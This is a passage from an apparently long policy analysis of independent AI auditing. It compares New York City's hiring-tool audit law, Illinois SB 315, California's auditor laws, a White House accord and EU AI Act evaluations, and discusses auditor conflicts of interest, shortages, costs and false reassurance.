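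Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can do one another's work, and there may be too few for frontier AI. Central payment does not require such a pool. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluation. The paper argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. This is close to true for assessments that need confidential material, but overstated in general because journalists and academics test products without permission.

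### Compliance counts in New York City

An independent auditor is of little use if a company can decide that it doesn't need an audit. Companies made that decision under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

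The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

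The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may think its tool is outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

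City officials did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's telephone hotline misdirected three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools.

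The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The comptroller's review suggests that weak enforcement was also to blame. Neither problem has much to do with the quality of the auditors, and paying them from a central city fund would not solve either one.

### The current mandates and pledges

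Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Other governments have made rules for auditors, accepted voluntary pledges or given officials the power to evaluate models themselves.

| Measure | Who must be audited | By whom | How often | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A third party that the developer chooses | Every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
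| California SB 813 | Nobody | State-designated organisations, if a company hires one | No schedule | Depends on the contract | Organisations report yearly to the state on their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Only registered auditors from 2029 | No schedule | Depends on the contract | Public register of auditors; the client receives the audit report |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody (it orders a study of licensing) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
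| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An external auditor that each company hires | No date for finishing | Not in the dated commitments | Not in the dated commitments |
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Case by case | API, source code and other technical means | No automatic publication |

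#### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, so a company has much less freedom than a New York employer to decide that the law does not apply to it. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The required audit does not directly cover the Act's incident-reporting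 rules, because they are in a different section.

The auditor must have relevant experience and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings.

Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly let auditors run tests on a model, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether "materials" includes the model itself.

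In their report, the auditors must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. They must also disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, although the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. Officials may therefore have to rely on the same text as the public when deciding whether to investigate.

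A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Developers also violate the law if they break their own safety frameworks, so a critical audit report could give the Attorney General grounds for a case, although the report is not itself a violation.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. The Act's audit rules do not require the developer to explain the change. By comparison, publicly traded US companies must tell investors when they replace their financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one.

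A federal law could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead if those rules include independent audits and incident reporting at least as strict as its own. The proposed FRONTIER Act, if passed, would have to meet that test before developers could rely on it in Illinois, unless it overrode state law.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires companies to be audited. SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an "independent verification organization", which the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers and deployers do not have to hire one.

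Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for recognising these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the audited company's control. An organisation may accept payment from the company at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must report to the state every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

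A more ambitious earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, would have created a commission to write both minimum standards, based on California's legal requirements, and advanced safety standards. The enacted law instead has the agency consult working groups and draw on existing standards.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it prohibits unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. So a journalist who tests a chatbot for a news story would probably not have to register.

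Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. They also may not audit a company if they have a relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the law also banned auditors from working for the company for 12 months before and 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the enacted law does not include those periods, so an auditor may be able to accept a job with the company soon after signing the report.

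Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the SB 813 criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and to set up the register by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029. Newsom also asked for advice on whether verification organisations should work inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers.

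The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would replace this optional system with mandatory continuing oversight. The Governor of California says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The requirement would cover models that a company never releases, such as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

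A California bill followed within three weeks. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the Assure Act would require these auditors and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. As of 7 December it was only a proposal.

#### Virginia

Virginia's HB 797 requires only a study, though it is sometimes listed with these laws. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that a legislative commission must both investigate how the state could license independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. It is an advocacy group that supports such laws and contributed to the bills in Illinois and California.

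#### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord with four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

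A company could keep the auditing promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. That date is also four months before California has to publish its criteria for recognising verification organisations, so the six companies must choose auditors without those criteria.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because a voluntary promise to hire an auditor has little value if any firm can qualify as one.

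#### The European Union

The European Commission can have a model evaluated without waiting for the company to hire an auditor. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to do this when a provider's documents are not enough to judge whether a general-purpose model complies with the AI Act. It can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's AI Office can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

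This is closer to the Gujarat reform than any of the American measures are, because a public authority chooses the evaluator. But the Commission evaluates models only when it decides to, and it needs enough specialists to do so.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also arrange outside evaluations of models with systemic risk. They can avoid this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published a report, which the European Commission presents in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

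### Ties between auditors and companies

The American laws prohibit the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as fees that depend on the result, but allow others. For example, auditors can sell other services to the companies they audit. An audit firm that also advises a company on its safety framework would be judging its own advice, and it might soften its findings to keep the larger advisory contract.

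Financial auditing has already had this problem. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's own collapse as proof that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

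In 2002, Congress barred financial auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also created a board that inspects audit firms and reviews samples of their work. No AI law in the United States yet requires similar routine inspections of AI auditors. California can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from its register, but a complaint is unlikely if the company liked the report and nobody else saw the evidence.

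The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for the annual audits of very large online platforms such as X. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. A firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

Evaluators have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says evaluation organisations should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder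 for a company to influence the public verdict by choosing one sympathetic evaluator.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in a longer set of independence rules from the same forum. Bak-Coleman writes that the rules' employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluation organisation can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one invented example, an evaluator leaves an AI company, receives funding from the charity of one of its investors, and is offered a job there at four times the salary during the evaluation.

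Banning some of these ties would also exclude people with useful experience, since much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies. Disclosure and a waiting period between jobs would be less drastic. Neither would solve another problem Bak-Coleman raises, the evaluator's hope of future access. A nonprofit that takes no money from a company may still need its permission to study the next model. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, but only partly if the company could still choose the evaluator, as in Illinois.

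### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

An assessor of a frontier developer may need to understand model training, cybersecurity, biological risks and corporate records, and few organisations have all these skills. The forum's proposal for several evaluators at each company would increase demand for the organisations that do. If six companies each wanted three teams, and only six teams were qualified, each team would have to work for three competing companies.

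Mandates could also increase the supply of auditors. Audit firms have little reason to train specialists if nobody has to hire them, and Illinois gives the firms until 2028 to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and says some people think making it a profession would help. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". But companies may hire whoever is available, and these first audits could set low expectations for later ones.

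Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, Bennett told legislators that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits. The chief executive of BABL AI, which sells AI audits, testified in favour of the bill.

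Bennett was right that standards are immature. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues are one attempt to describe how thorough an audit is, but no US law requires them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. It also finds little agreement about which risks matter most.

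Auditors can answer useful questions without a complete theory of AI safety. If a company's framework promises a test before every release, an auditor can check whether the test took place and whether the company published an honest summary. Illinois mainly requires this kind of check. A register can also help before detailed standards exist, because it identifies who did an audit and gives people somewhere to report misconduct.

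### Cost

The Illinois law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them less than 1 per cent of revenue. Neither the imagined pharmacy chain nor a start-up that builds on someone else's model would need one. Audits could become a heavy burden for small companies if California extended mandatory testing to all AI companies, as its November recommendations suggest. Lawmakers could then base the requirements on the product's risk or subsidise audits for small firms.

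Small audit firms could also struggle with the cost of regulation. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that the bill as then drafted would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees covered all of this and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees at that level would favour large consulting firms, which are also more likely to have other business with the companies they audit.

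### False reassurance

A poor audit may be worse than none if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

The last danger is greatest when an audit affects a company's legal liability. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Under the enacted version, a court in such a case can treat an audit as relevant evidence and still find that the company was careless.

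Customers may find it harder than judges to know how much weight to give an audit. Suppose the pharmacy chain advertises that its chatbot runs on an "independently audited" model. The developer may have passed an Illinois audit of its framework for preventing catastrophes. That audit would not have checked whether the chatbot recommends the wrong dose of paracetamol for a baby, though a parent could reasonably assume that it had.
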